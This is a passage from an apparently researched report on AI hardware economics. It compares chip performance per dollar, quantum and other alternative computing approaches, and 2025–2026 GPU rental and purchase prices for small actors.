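Weighting by spending makes the 2026 study a better guide to what buyers got, but it covers only three years and one big change of chip generation. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips came to make up nearly 80% of spending. The 49% trend is fitted through a flat stretch and a jump, so it is little help in predicting when the next jump will come. The series also ends before the rise in rental and memory prices in 2026. It isn't clear that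 progress has sped up, because the study's range overlaps with the earlier estimate for machine-learning GPUs, which put the doubling time between 1.54 and 3.13 years.

### Who receives the gain

In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar at the end of 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivered 4.4 times. The comparison favours the custom chips because it uses what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while the price of an H100 includes Nvidia's high margin. Until recently, outsiders couldn't buy TPUs.

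Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, expected specialisation to divide computer users. A specialised chip offers a "one-time jump" in performance, and general-purpose chips then catch up. In the early 2000s, general-purpose chips improved by 48% a year, so a tenfold lead lasted about six years. Since 2008 they have improved by less than 10% a year, so the same lead lasts more than 24 years and designing a specialised chip pays off far more often.

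A specialised chip still needs a large market to repay its design costs. By one calculation, a chip 100 times as fast as a general-purpose one must sell about 15,000 units to do so when general-purpose chips improve by 8% a year, down from 83,000 when they improved faster. Users with enough demand move to specialised chips. The rest stay on general-purpose chips, which improve even more slowly because the users who left no longer help pay for their development.

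Cloud rental could break this link, because the cloud company pays for the design and small customers share the result. TPU prices show that it does so only partly. heise online's *KI-Chips* gives the v6e a 16-bit speed of 918 trillion FLOP/s and a European price of $2.08 an hour on a one-year commitment. The same commitment costs $1.89 in the United States, according to Spheron, a rival cloud vendor. At the H100 contract rates of October 2025 and March 2026, a dollar of v6e rental buys between 24% less and 15% more peak computation than a dollar of H100 rental. Renters therefore get almost none of the nearly sixfold advantage. Some of it could never reach them, because rent also has to cover electricity, buildings and networks.

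Renters benefit as the chips improve. Google Cloud listed the previous model, the v5e, at $1.20 an hour on demand for 197 trillion FLOP/s. The v6e, listed at $2.70 an hour, provides about twice as much computation per dollar. *Lots Of Questions On Google’s “Trillium” TPU v6, A Few Answers*, published by The Next Platform, estimates that the rental cost of interruptible machines per unit of performance has fallen 14.5-fold since 2017. That estimate relies partly on guessed prices and measures performance in the shortest number format each chip supports.

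Very large customers get better terms. Google opened Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, to customers in November 2025 and claims it has more than four times the v6e's performance per chip, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans to use up to a million TPUs. Spheron reports that Google has published no list price for Ironwood, and cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic pays about $1.60 an hour per chip. If that estimate and Google's performance claim are both right, Anthropic pays about a third as much per unit of performance as a customer on a three-year v6e commitment at $1.22 an hour. Part of that difference comes from the newer chip, but small customers can't get the same price.

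Owners also design these chips around their own needs. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* attributes the company's gains to designing the chip, network, software and model architecture together. An outsider with a different kind of model will probably gain less.

Cerebras and Groq, which design chips for running models, offer another means of access. Both keep a model's parameters in memory on the chip. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole wafer, while Groq spreads a model over many smaller chips. By Dally's figures, reading a number from a small on-chip memory takes less than a hundredth of the energy needed to read it from ordinary memory chips. Peak speed doesn't reflect this advantage. Epoch AI lists Groq's first chip at 7.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, little more than a third of the H100's speed.

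Few small actors could keep such a system busy, but both companies charge by the token, so a customer can use one for a few dollars. Customers can run only the models each company supports and can't use the service to train a model from scratch. It is hard to tell how much of the hardware's advantage reaches them, because Epoch AI's study doesn't cover either company's chips, and token prices also depend on margins and on how full the operator keeps its batches.

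Thompson and Spanuth's division seems to depend more on the kind of calculation than on the size of the user. A small group training a language model needs the same matrix multiplications as Google, and Nvidia puts matrix units even in gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, which has a third of the H100's 16-bit speed. People who need other kinds of arithmetic do worse. Epoch AI noticed years ago that newer GPUs were much slower at the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific computing, and concluded that chip makers had stopped prioritising it. Its table now lists the GB300's generation at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit integer operations per second, about 3% of the GB200's speed.

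## Quantum, neuromorphic and other alternatives to conventional chips

Matrix units and shorter numbers improved conventional chips, in which transistors switch between 0 and 1 and data travels between memory and arithmetic circuits. Developers of machines that compute in other ways often claim gains of a thousandfold or more, usually in energy or in the number of steps. These gains don't translate directly into cheaper AI. Five years of electricity costs about a tenth as much as an H100, so a chip that matched the H100 in price and speed but used no power would save its owner only about 9% of the combined cost. To change what small actors can afford, a new technology has to do the same work on cheaper hardware or reduce the amount of work needed.

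### Qubits and error correction

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be single ions or superconducting circuits. Each qubit is described by two numbers called amplitudes, and the squares of their sizes are the probabilities that a measurement gives 0 or 1. Describing *n* qubits together takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, about 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits, and a single operation can change all of them. But measuring the qubits gives only *n* ordinary bits and destroys the other information in the amplitudes. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do this for only a few kinds of problem. The clearest examples are simulating molecules and materials, and breaking some widely used encryption.

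Qubits are also fragile. Lupa.cz's *Přenos kvantových klíčů a dat v jedné optice* gives a success rate of 99.921% for two-qubit operations on Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios machine. That is about 8 failures in 10,000, and a useful program may need millions of operations. Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures certain combinations of the physical qubits to locate errors without revealing the stored information, and a conventional computer works out how to correct them.

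In October 2026, Quantinuum reported about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking on Helios. Google's Willow chip had 772 in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. The best version of Quantinuum's code used 37 physical qubits for each logical one. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that errors fell about twelvefold each time the code grew, from 7 physical qubits to 19 and then to 37. From this, Quantinuum projects that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical ones with error rates of one in a trillion. That fits the trend, since about six more such steps would reach that rate with roughly 300 physical qubits for each logical one. The record is for storing information, and the error rate was about ten times higher in a simple operation between two logical qubits.

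### Why quadratic speedups don't pay

Many proposed uses of quantum computers in machine learning rely on a quadratic speedup. For example, Grover's search algorithm finds one item among a trillion with about a million evaluations instead of about a trillion. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) calculated whether that speedup is enough. They compared a hypothetical quantum computer of the coming decades, with 10,000 logical qubits, to a single conventional chip with as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor.

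1. Each operation on the quantum computer takes 10 microseconds, and a 16-bit multiplication takes 200 of them in sequence, or 2 milliseconds.
2. One multiplier occupies about 474 logical qubits, most of which prepare special states that the multiplication uses up. The machine has room for 21 multipliers, which together perform 10,500 multiplications a second.
3. The conventional chip performs 550 trillion a second, about 52 billion times as many.
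4. If the quantum algorithm needs *N* evaluations of some function, the conventional one needs *N*². The quantum computer therefore wins only when *N* is above 52 billion.
5. Even if each evaluation were a single multiplication, 52 billion of them would take the quantum computer about two months.

Hoefler and colleagues set a time limit of about two weeks (10⁶ seconds). With a quadratic speedup, each evaluation could then include only a fifth of a multiplication. More generally, if the conventional computer needs *Nᵏ* evaluations, the break-even point is the (*k* − 1)th root of 52 billion.

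| Speedup | Evaluations to break even | 16-bit multiplications allowed per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (*k* = 2) | 52 billion | 0.2 |
| Cubic (*k* = 3) | 229,000 | 45,800 |
| Quartic (*k* = 4) | 3,700 | 2.8 million |

The assumptions favour the quantum computer, because they ignore several of its overheads and compare it with only one conventional chip. If the search divides well among 1,000 chips, the break-even point for a quadratic speedup rises a thousandfold. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion, finding poor prospects for quadratic speedups and much better ones for quartic speedups. Even quartic speedups aren't guaranteed to help, because a better growth rate doesn't imply a faster answer at any particular problem size, as *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*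 (2026) points out.

### Loading data, and classical algorithms that caught up

Some quantum algorithms offer, in theory, far more than a quartic speedup. The best-known one solves certain systems of linear equations in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of their size. This could be useful for neural networks, which consist largely of linear algebra, but the algorithm needs its data in quantum form, and loading that data is slow. Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical quantum computer reads a billion bits a second, a ten-thousandth of the conventional chip's rate. At two bytes per parameter, it would take almost two minutes to read a 7-billion-parameter model once, compared with about four milliseconds for an H100. Getting a long answer out is also slow, because every measurement destroys the quantum state and the machine has to prepare it again.

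In other cases, the speedup came from assumptions about the data. In 2016, Kerenidis and Prakash presented a quantum algorithm for recommending products that looked exponentially faster than any classical one. It relied on data arranged in a particular tree structure. Two years later, Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary computer with the same structure can also solve the problem in time that grows only logarithmically with the size of the data table, as *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) recounts. Her algorithm samples the largest entries more often instead of reading everything. Researchers then applied this technique to other quantum algorithms, including ones for linear regression.

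A smaller gap remains between quantum and classical algorithms. In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) proved that sampling methods like Tang's sometimes need about *ρ*⁴ queries to the data where a quantum computer needs *ρ*, which is larger when a matrix has many important directions. For *ρ* = 1,000, that is a trillion queries against a thousand. The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof, and the researchers verified it. By the table above, a quartic gap could be large enough to be useful. But the proof concerns specially constructed matrices, and the query count leaves out the work of loading the data into quantum memory, which nobody has built at a useful scale.

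*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a quantum computer to process a large dataset without storing it. The computer takes in one data sample at a time, rotates its qubits slightly in a way that depends on the sample, and discards the sample. After enough samples, the rotations add up to an operation that would otherwise require the whole dataset. In simulations with film reviews and gene-activity data, fewer than 60 logical qubits did as well as conventional methods that used ten thousand to a million times as much memory. The theoretical advantage is proven without relying on any conjecture about what conventional computers can't do.

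This is probably the best argument that quantum computers will matter for ordinary data, but the saving is in memory. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each, and any laptop has that much memory. The quantum computer still has to read all the data, and Zhao and colleagues concede that a conventional machine with enough memory may be faster. They also tested tasks much simpler than training a language model, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones.

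### Training on a quantum computer

Most experiments in quantum machine learning use circuits with adjustable settings. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times, and a conventional computer uses the results to estimate which way to adjust each setting. This resembles training a neural network, except that each run returns only a random sample.

Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues (2024) describe the main obstacle in *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing*. In a barren plateau, the effect of changing a setting on the error shrinks exponentially as the circuit gains qubits. The uncertainty of an average over *N* runs shrinks only as 1/√*N*, so with *n* qubits, an effect of size 2^(−*n*/2) takes about 2ⁿ runs to detect, or about 10¹⁵ runs for 50 qubits. IBM's Nighthawk r2 processor delivers up to 100,000 samples a second, according to IT-Online's *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk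 adds speed and quality* (2026). At that rate, finding the direction of a single adjustment would take more than 350 years.

Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit. But Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, found that a conventional computer could often simulate commonly used designs of this kind, given some initial data from a quantum device. There are exceptions. Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, a review from Google, cite a class of generative models that quantum computers can train efficiently and conventional ones apparently can't imitate. They also see a "substantial gap to practical applications".

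Small experiments give little reason for optimism. *Better than classical?* (2024) found that standard classical models systematically outperformed quantum ones. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of models and found no overall quantum advantage in prediction or training time, though the quantum models showed some promise at filtering out noise.

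Some language models have quantum parts, but those parts are tiny. In *Hybrid Quantum Transformer for Language Generation* (2025), Kong, Cui and colleagues used 10 qubits to replace about 10% of the parameters of a 150-million-parameter model. Ten qubits have only 1,024 amplitudes, so a laptop can simulate them easily. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (2026) uses quantum hardware only to run the finished model and trains the added parameters entirely on conventional machines. In *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), some models with quantum layers finished training in about half the 6.6 hours that the ordinary model took. However, the quantum runs stopped after two rounds without improvement and the ordinary one after five, so the shorter times don't demonstrate a speedup.

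Larger quantum computers could use a different method, which solves many training steps together as one huge system of linear equations. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, estimated when this would become faster than conventional methods for 100 training steps.

- If only solving the equations counts, the quantum computer wins from about 1,000 parameters, after roughly 30 years of computing.
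- Reading out just the 100 largest changes to the parameters moves the break-even point to about a million parameters and 10¹⁹ seconds.
- With the rest of the training process included, it moves to about 10²¹ parameters and more than 10²⁰ seconds, over 200 times the age of the universe.

These estimates could be far off in either direction. They assume a conventional computer that performs a billion operations a second, about a millionth of an H100's peak, which favors the quantum computer. But Wolf and colleagues used an older quantum solver, because nobody has published a full resource estimate for the better ones. Judging by the scaling formulas alone, a better solver might be several hundred thousand times as fast, so the two biases roughly cancel.

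Even a better solver wouldn't be enough, because a conventional computer has to calculate how the error depends on every parameter before the quantum computer can start. Ordinary training repeats this calculation at every step, while the quantum method does it once for 100 steps, so the quantum method can be at most about 100 times as fast over those steps, however large the model. That limit also assumes that training behaves smoothly enough to predict 100 steps from one starting point.

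### Quantum machines in 2026

The largest demonstrations of logical qubits are still small. *IBM and The University of Chicago Demonstrate Quantum Advantage* (IBM, 2026) reports a computation on 70 logical qubits with 468 "T gates", a kind of operation that takes many resources to protect from errors. The computation took about 15 minutes, and IBM says it would take infeasibly long with leading classical methods. But the task was to generate random samples that are hard to reproduce, which has no direct use in AI.

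The US Department of Energy wants 100 logical qubits running 100,000 such hard operations by late 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026). QuEra plans a machine with more than 256 logical qubits for the same year. IBM plans Starling for 2029, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations, as Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico* reports. Even if Starling used all 100 million operations for ordinary 16-bit multiplications, at Hoefler and colleagues' figure of 200 operations each it could complete only half a million, which an H100 does in about a nanosecond.

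Small actors can already use quantum computers, but they have little reason to use them for AI. qBraid offers hardware from 18 providers through one platform, according to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, and QuEra plans to offer its 2028 machine through Amazon's cloud. IBM (2026) says in *IBM Quantum Nighthawk Demonstrates New Levels of Speed and Quality* that the energy company E.ON achieved a 15-fold speedup in quantum machine learning, but the baseline was an older IBM quantum processor, not a conventional chip.

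### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by storing parameters next to the circuits that use them and by computing only when something changes. In the usual design, each artificial neuron keeps a running total. When another neuron sends it a signal, called a spike, the chip adds the strength of that connection to the total. Between spikes, the total slowly decays. Once it passes a threshold, the neuron sends out its own spike and resets the total to zero. If only a tenth of the neurons spike at a given moment, the chip needs about a tenth of the additions it would need if all of them did. This works well for a camera watching a mostly empty room but less well for ordinary language models, in which most neurons are active for every token.

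Intel's neuromorphic research chip, Loihi 2, has up to a million artificial neurons. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel claimed that it performs more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, less than twice the 9 trillion that Dally gives for the H100. Intel's figure also comes from a synthetic workload, in which a network with most of its connections removed processed random noise.

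*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a more realistic test, using a 370-million-parameter language model redesigned to avoid matrix multiplication. The researchers extrapolated from a preliminary implementation to estimate up to three times the throughput of conventional language models on a small GPU for portable devices, at half the energy. The design puts each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip, or about 15 million parameters per chip. At that density, all of Hala Point would hold about 18 billion parameters, while a server with eight H100s can hold Beam's 501 billion. Access is also limited, since the researchers used software that Intel makes available to members of its neuromorphic research community.

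SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible. It has 152 small ARM processors that exchange short messages, and researchers can program them to run either spiking or ordinary neural networks. Researchers have run gesture recognition and a small language model on it, both far below the scale of commercial AI.

IBM's NorthPole has produced the most impressive numbers, though it doesn't use spikes. It keeps 224 megabytes of memory beside its arithmetic circuits and uses no external memory. IBM researchers reported in *Science* in 2023 that, when running ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, it used a twenty-fifth as much energy per image as Nvidia's V100, a GPU made on a similar 12 nm process. A year later, they ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 NorthPole cards at under a millisecond per token. IBM advertised this as 47 times faster and 73 times more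 energy-efficient than GPUs, but the two figures compare NorthPole with different GPUs. It was 47 times as fast as the most energy-efficient GPU in the test and 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest one.

NorthPole only runs trained models, so it can't help with training. Large models also require many chips, with Beam needing more than 1,100 even at 4 bits per parameter. As with Cerebras and Groq, a small actor could realistically use such a system only if a company sold access to it by the token.

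### Analogue and optical computing

Analogue in-memory chips store each parameter as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and take their inputs as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. A grid of cells can therefore multiply a vector by a matrix in one step without moving any parameters. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, IBM researchers described a speech-recognition chip with 35 million cells that reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, with accuracy close to that of ordinary software. That is about a third higher than Dally's figure for the H100, even though the IBM chip was made on an older 14 nm process. However, the cells are imprecise and their conductance drifts. Converting signals between analogue and digital form also uses up much of the energy saved.

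Optical processors represent numbers by properties of light, such as its brightness. Adjustable components multiply the numbers by changing the light as it passes through, and detectors add up the results. In 2025, engineers at the US company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that their processor ran image-recognition, language and game-playing networks at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It used about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion operations per joule. This was less efficient than a conventional H100 chip, which reaches about 1.4 trillion operations per joule at its rated peak speed and 700 watts. Light loses little energy, but the lasers, detectors and converters use a lot of it, and noise limits precision.

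These prototypes are too small for large models, so a small actor has no practical use for them yet.

### Thermodynamic and reversible computing

Thermodynamic computers use the random electrical noise that other chips suppress. Engineers design a circuit in which a state of energy *E* occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), and let noise move the circuit from state to state. Reading the circuit then gives random samples from a distribution the engineers chose. Such sampling suits diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into a picture step by step. The hardware is at an early stage. A prototype that the company Normal Computing described in 2025 had eight coupled cells on a circuit board and could invert an 8 × 8 matrix.

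*Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates a more than ten-million-fold energy advantage over a digital network on a simple task, and *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) gives a theoretical gain of about the same size for generating images. Neither figure comes from running a large model on thermodynamic hardware.

A new chip's apparent efficiency also depends on the baseline. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) measured an Nvidia A100 generating 3.56 billion random numbers per joule, while the published figures it collected imply between about 0.1 and 1.5 billion. The same new chip could therefore look 2 to 28 times better against a published baseline than against the measured one. Greater accuracy can also require more energy or time. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) derives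 limits on the combination of energy, time and error, so a device can't keep reducing all three at once.

Reversible computers are designed to avoid the heat that comes from erasing information. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasure, so a computer that keeps enough information to run its steps backwards could in principle use less energy. Tomašev and colleagues cite a result that any computation of *T* steps on *n* bits can run reversibly with about *n* log *T* bits and slightly more steps. For a trillion steps, that means roughly 40 times the memory, ignoring constant factors. The circuits also have to switch slowly to recover electrical charge before it turns into heat. Slower circuits and more memory require more hardware, which is a bad trade when the chip costs ten times as much as its electricity.

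### Could any of them lower the cost of AI by 2030?

None of these machines seems likely to make training a large model cheaper before the end of 2030. If conventional AI chips keep doubling their performance per dollar every 1.7 years, a dollar will buy about five times as much computation by then. An alternative would have to improve on that, and its developers would also need software that can run existing models on it.

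Running models is the more promising use. Inference spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and NorthPole shows that it can be much faster when the parameters are stored next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Groq and Cerebras already sell access to chips that use the same approach. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so users will probably get faster answers before much cheaper ones.

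Quantum computing is improving quickly, so it could still surprise people. Quantinuum's record error rate in October was a tenth of its September record. Researchers at Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra have also used language models to redesign error-corrected quantum circuits. According to Lupa.cz, this reduced the combined use of qubits and time by a factor of between 4 and more than 9,100 in eight tasks. But even if a redesign reduced the resources needed for Starling's multiplications by a factor of 9,100, all the operations the machine can run would match only about nine microseconds of work on an H100. Quantum computers need a large speedup on a problem with little data to make up for such slow arithmetic, and nobody has found one for training language models.

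Tomašev and colleagues suspect that quantum computers will first contribute to AI by producing training data. A quantum computer could simulate molecules that are hard to model or measure, and a conventional AI system could learn from the results. A small group could use the data, or a model trained on it, if the owners released either one.

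## Renting and buying: what computing power costs on the market

Better chips make computing cheaper for renters only if the chips' owners pass on the savings. Competition between owners pushed rental prices down from 2023 to 2025. Prices rose again in 2026, although Nvidia had been selling much faster chips for over a year.

### Ways to rent

The best-known sellers are the general-purpose clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers. Specialist firms such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, known as neoclouds, mostly rent out GPUs and often charge less. On marketplaces such as Vast.ai, owners rent out spare machines, sometimes a single gaming PC.

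Prices also depend on how long the customer commits for. SemiAnalysis divides the market roughly as follows.

- On-demand rental is by the hour, with no commitment. Providers set a fixed price and rarely change it, so when demand rises, the machines run out before the price moves.
- Interruptible or "spot" rental is usually cheaper, but the provider can take the machine back at short notice. It suits training runs that save their progress regularly, and password guessing, which can resume anywhere.
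- Contracts run from three months to about three years. Buyer and seller negotiate the price in private.
- AI developers sign for four or five years and take huge clusters, often with 24,000 to 48,000 chips or more.

Contracts of a year or longer typically require the customer to pay a quarter of the price in advance. At the March 2026 rate of $2.35 per GPU-hour, a server with eight H100s costs about $165,000 for a year, so the advance payment is about $41,000. An individual with $10,000 can't pay that and has to rent at on-demand prices. The median advertised rate in mid-October 2026 was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, $10,000 buys about 2,800 H100-hours, a third less than the 4,300 it would buy at $2.35.

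### Why quoted prices disagree

No exchange publishes what buyers actually pay. TNW's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* notes that two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without knowing it. In the same week as the $3.53 median, an index of completed neocloud rentals was $2.74. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly because they use different data and periods, so the 79-cent gap doesn't measure the usual discount.

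Advertised prices can also be misleadingly low. In September 2026, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which shows the cheapest current offer for each chip, listed an H100 at 16 cents an hour. That offer was probably for an interruptible or unreliable machine, and nobody could plan a project around it. The same table listed Nvidia's newer B200 from $3.06 an hour, while SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was asking around $15 that autumn for short rentals of small B200 clusters.

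Exchanges hope to make the market more orderly with futures, contracts that fix a price for a later date. CME Group, which runs one of the largest futures exchanges, planned to start trading them on 5 October 2026. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that the launch has been delayed and that the contracts still need regulatory approval. It isn't clear whether GPU-hours are similar enough to trade as a commodity.

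### The H100 since 2023

The peak price most often given for renting an H100 is $8 an hour. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, says that rents fell from that peak to $2.85–3.50 by December 2025. He dates the peak to late 2024, which can't be right for the market as a whole, since he also cites an index that stood at $3.06 in September 2024. The shortage was at its worst in 2023. According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, providers at that time pushed customers into contracts of three to five years at $4 or more an hour, often with half or all of the money upfront. AI start-ups accepted these terms because they gave them priority for new machines.

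SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives three measures. Its ranges cover the middle half of the collected prices, and its composite combines advertised prices with a survey of contracts.

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | not given | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
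| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | sold out | not given |

The composite fell by 58% between late 2023 and March 2026, but the midpoint of the price range for one-year contracts fell by only about a fifth between late 2023 and April 2026. Most of the drop in H100 prices therefore came from the disappearance of the very high rates that customers without a contract had been paying. This helped small actors, because they were the ones paying those rates.

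The composite also did not reflect the start of the 2026 shortage. It fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October and March, while the middle of the one-year range rose from $1.70 to $2.35. SemiAnalysis explains that providers often adjust their posted prices only after the contract market has moved. Tom Tunguz (2026), an investor, says almost the opposite, that the spot market leads contracts by about 90 days, based on data from Ornn, which brokers short rentals and publishes its own index. Both could be right, since posted prices can move differently from the prices of completed short-term deals.

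Press reports also disagree about the rest of 2026, even when they describe the same post by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which used Ornn's data. Asianet Newsable reports that rents have risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%, 111% and 143%, and 9% for the older A100. iXBT probably read the wrong chart, because Asianet gives 9% to 143% as how far rents stood above the value implied by steady depreciation over six years. The H100 figures fit this explanation. Nine months of depreciation take about 13% off the starting value, so a price that has risen 35% is about 55% above the depreciated value. The H200 figures don't fit, because a price that has risen 160% should be more than 160% above the depreciated value. For the H100, 35% still seems the better figure.

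iXBT also has H100 rents falling to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, just when SemiAnalysis saw one-year contracts climb. Even the direction of the market early in the year depended on which rentals one counted.

Posted prices caught up later. Amazon raised the price of its Capacity Blocks, short reservations booked in advance, from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October, according to Joan Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* (2026). Lambda, Runpod and Nebius also raised their prices.

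### Why rents rose

In November 2025, a16z's *Charts of the Week* noted the first sign that H100 rents might not keep falling, when CoreWeave reported that customers were renewing contracts at only 5% below the original price. Until then, most observers had expected rents to keep falling as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. By March, SemiAnalysis was hearing of renewals at exactly the rate signed two or three years earlier.

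Inference was the main source of new demand. AI agents use far more tokens than a chat does because they call a model many times to complete a long task, and people were also generating more images and video. Rental prices support this explanation, since H200 rents rose several times as much as H100 rents. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has about three-quarters more memory, and its memory is faster. This makes it better suited to inference, which is usually limited by memory.

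Rising memory prices reduced the supply of GPUs for rent at the same time. SemiAnalysis estimated that in early 2026 contract prices for the two main kinds of ordinary memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their own prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud operators no longer expected to earn enough from new machines, so they delayed or cancelled their purchases.

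Long contracts tied up much of the remaining capacity. AI developers renewed their contracts for old H100 clusters, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026. FeedBagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* reports that CoreWeave raised prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, renting one eight-GPU server for three years cost about $494,000, or half of a small group's budget.

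Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each cause contributed. SemiAnalysis also sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has an interest in an active market.

### Sold out

For small buyers, availability was often a bigger problem than price. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. Customers kept the machines they had, even after price increases, because they feared they wouldn't get them back. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none, and some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers.

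A small group with $1 million could rent 48 H100s for a year at the contract rate. The same GPU-hours would cover about 190 H100s for three months, which suits a training run better, but a provider with a waiting list has little reason to agree to such a short contract. Some renters got short-term capacity by subletting parts of other people's clusters, and brokers such as Ornn now match start-ups with spare short-term capacity.

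The Chinese market had the same problem in September. *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, a report from the price service Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), describes a customer who offered up to 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for three months, when the highest going rate was 87,000, and still found none. SMM concluded that availability had replaced price as the main constraint.

The market cooled a little in late November. According to a SemiAnalysis note cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, SpaceX cut its asking price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Ornn's H200 index had fallen 16% since early November, though the going rate was still $6.53. SpaceX was also seeking new tenants for about 50,000 H200s at around $5, because Anthropic might not renew its lease. Neither company has confirmed this, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu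 hạ nhiệt* (2026).

CafeF also quotes analysts at New Street Research, who think SpaceX has only brought small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid, and who do not see a collapse. If they are right, small customers paid roughly 25% to 55% more than those two companies for the same chips during the shortage.

### Gaming cards

People who want to own their hardware usually start with a gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the fastest of its generation, launched at $1,999 in early 2025. TNW's *GPU prices are approaching 2.5x their launch cost* (2026) reports an Asus version priced at $4,982. A buyer had ordered the same card for $4,429, but the order fell through when Asus said it could no longer supply it at that price. Comparing these prices with $1,999 somewhat overstates the rise, because the Asus card is a premium version and $1,999 was the price of Nvidia's own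 basic card.

Asus and Gigabyte blamed their January price increases on the memory shortage and raised prices again later in the year. Their increases also added $141 to the price of the old RTX 3060, which Nvidia had brought back as an affordable option. An individual with $10,000 could have bought five RTX 5090s at the launch price, but can now buy only two, at nearly $5,000 each, with almost nothing left for the rest of the computer.

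### Renting or buying

Buying pays off once the owner has used the hardware for long enough:

break-even hours = purchase price ÷ (hourly rent − hourly running cost).

Hashrate Index's *Announcement* puts the median asking price of a new eight-GPU H100 server at $324,438 ($40,555 per GPU) and that of a refurbished one at $30,750 per GPU. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour. The table below assumes that an RTX 5090 rents for 50 cents an hour and uses 9 cents of electricity an hour.

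| Hardware | Purchase price | Rent avoided per hour | Break-even | If used day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, new | $40,555 | $2.35 | 17,800 hours | 2.0 years |
| H100, new | $40,555 | $3.53 | 11,700 hours | 1.3 years |
| H100, refurbished | $30,750 | $2.35 | 13,500 hours | 1.5 years |
| RTX 5090 at its 2026 price | $4,982 | $0.50 | 12,000 hours | 1.4 years |
| RTX 5090 at its launch price | $1,999 | $0.50 | 4,800 hours | 7 months |

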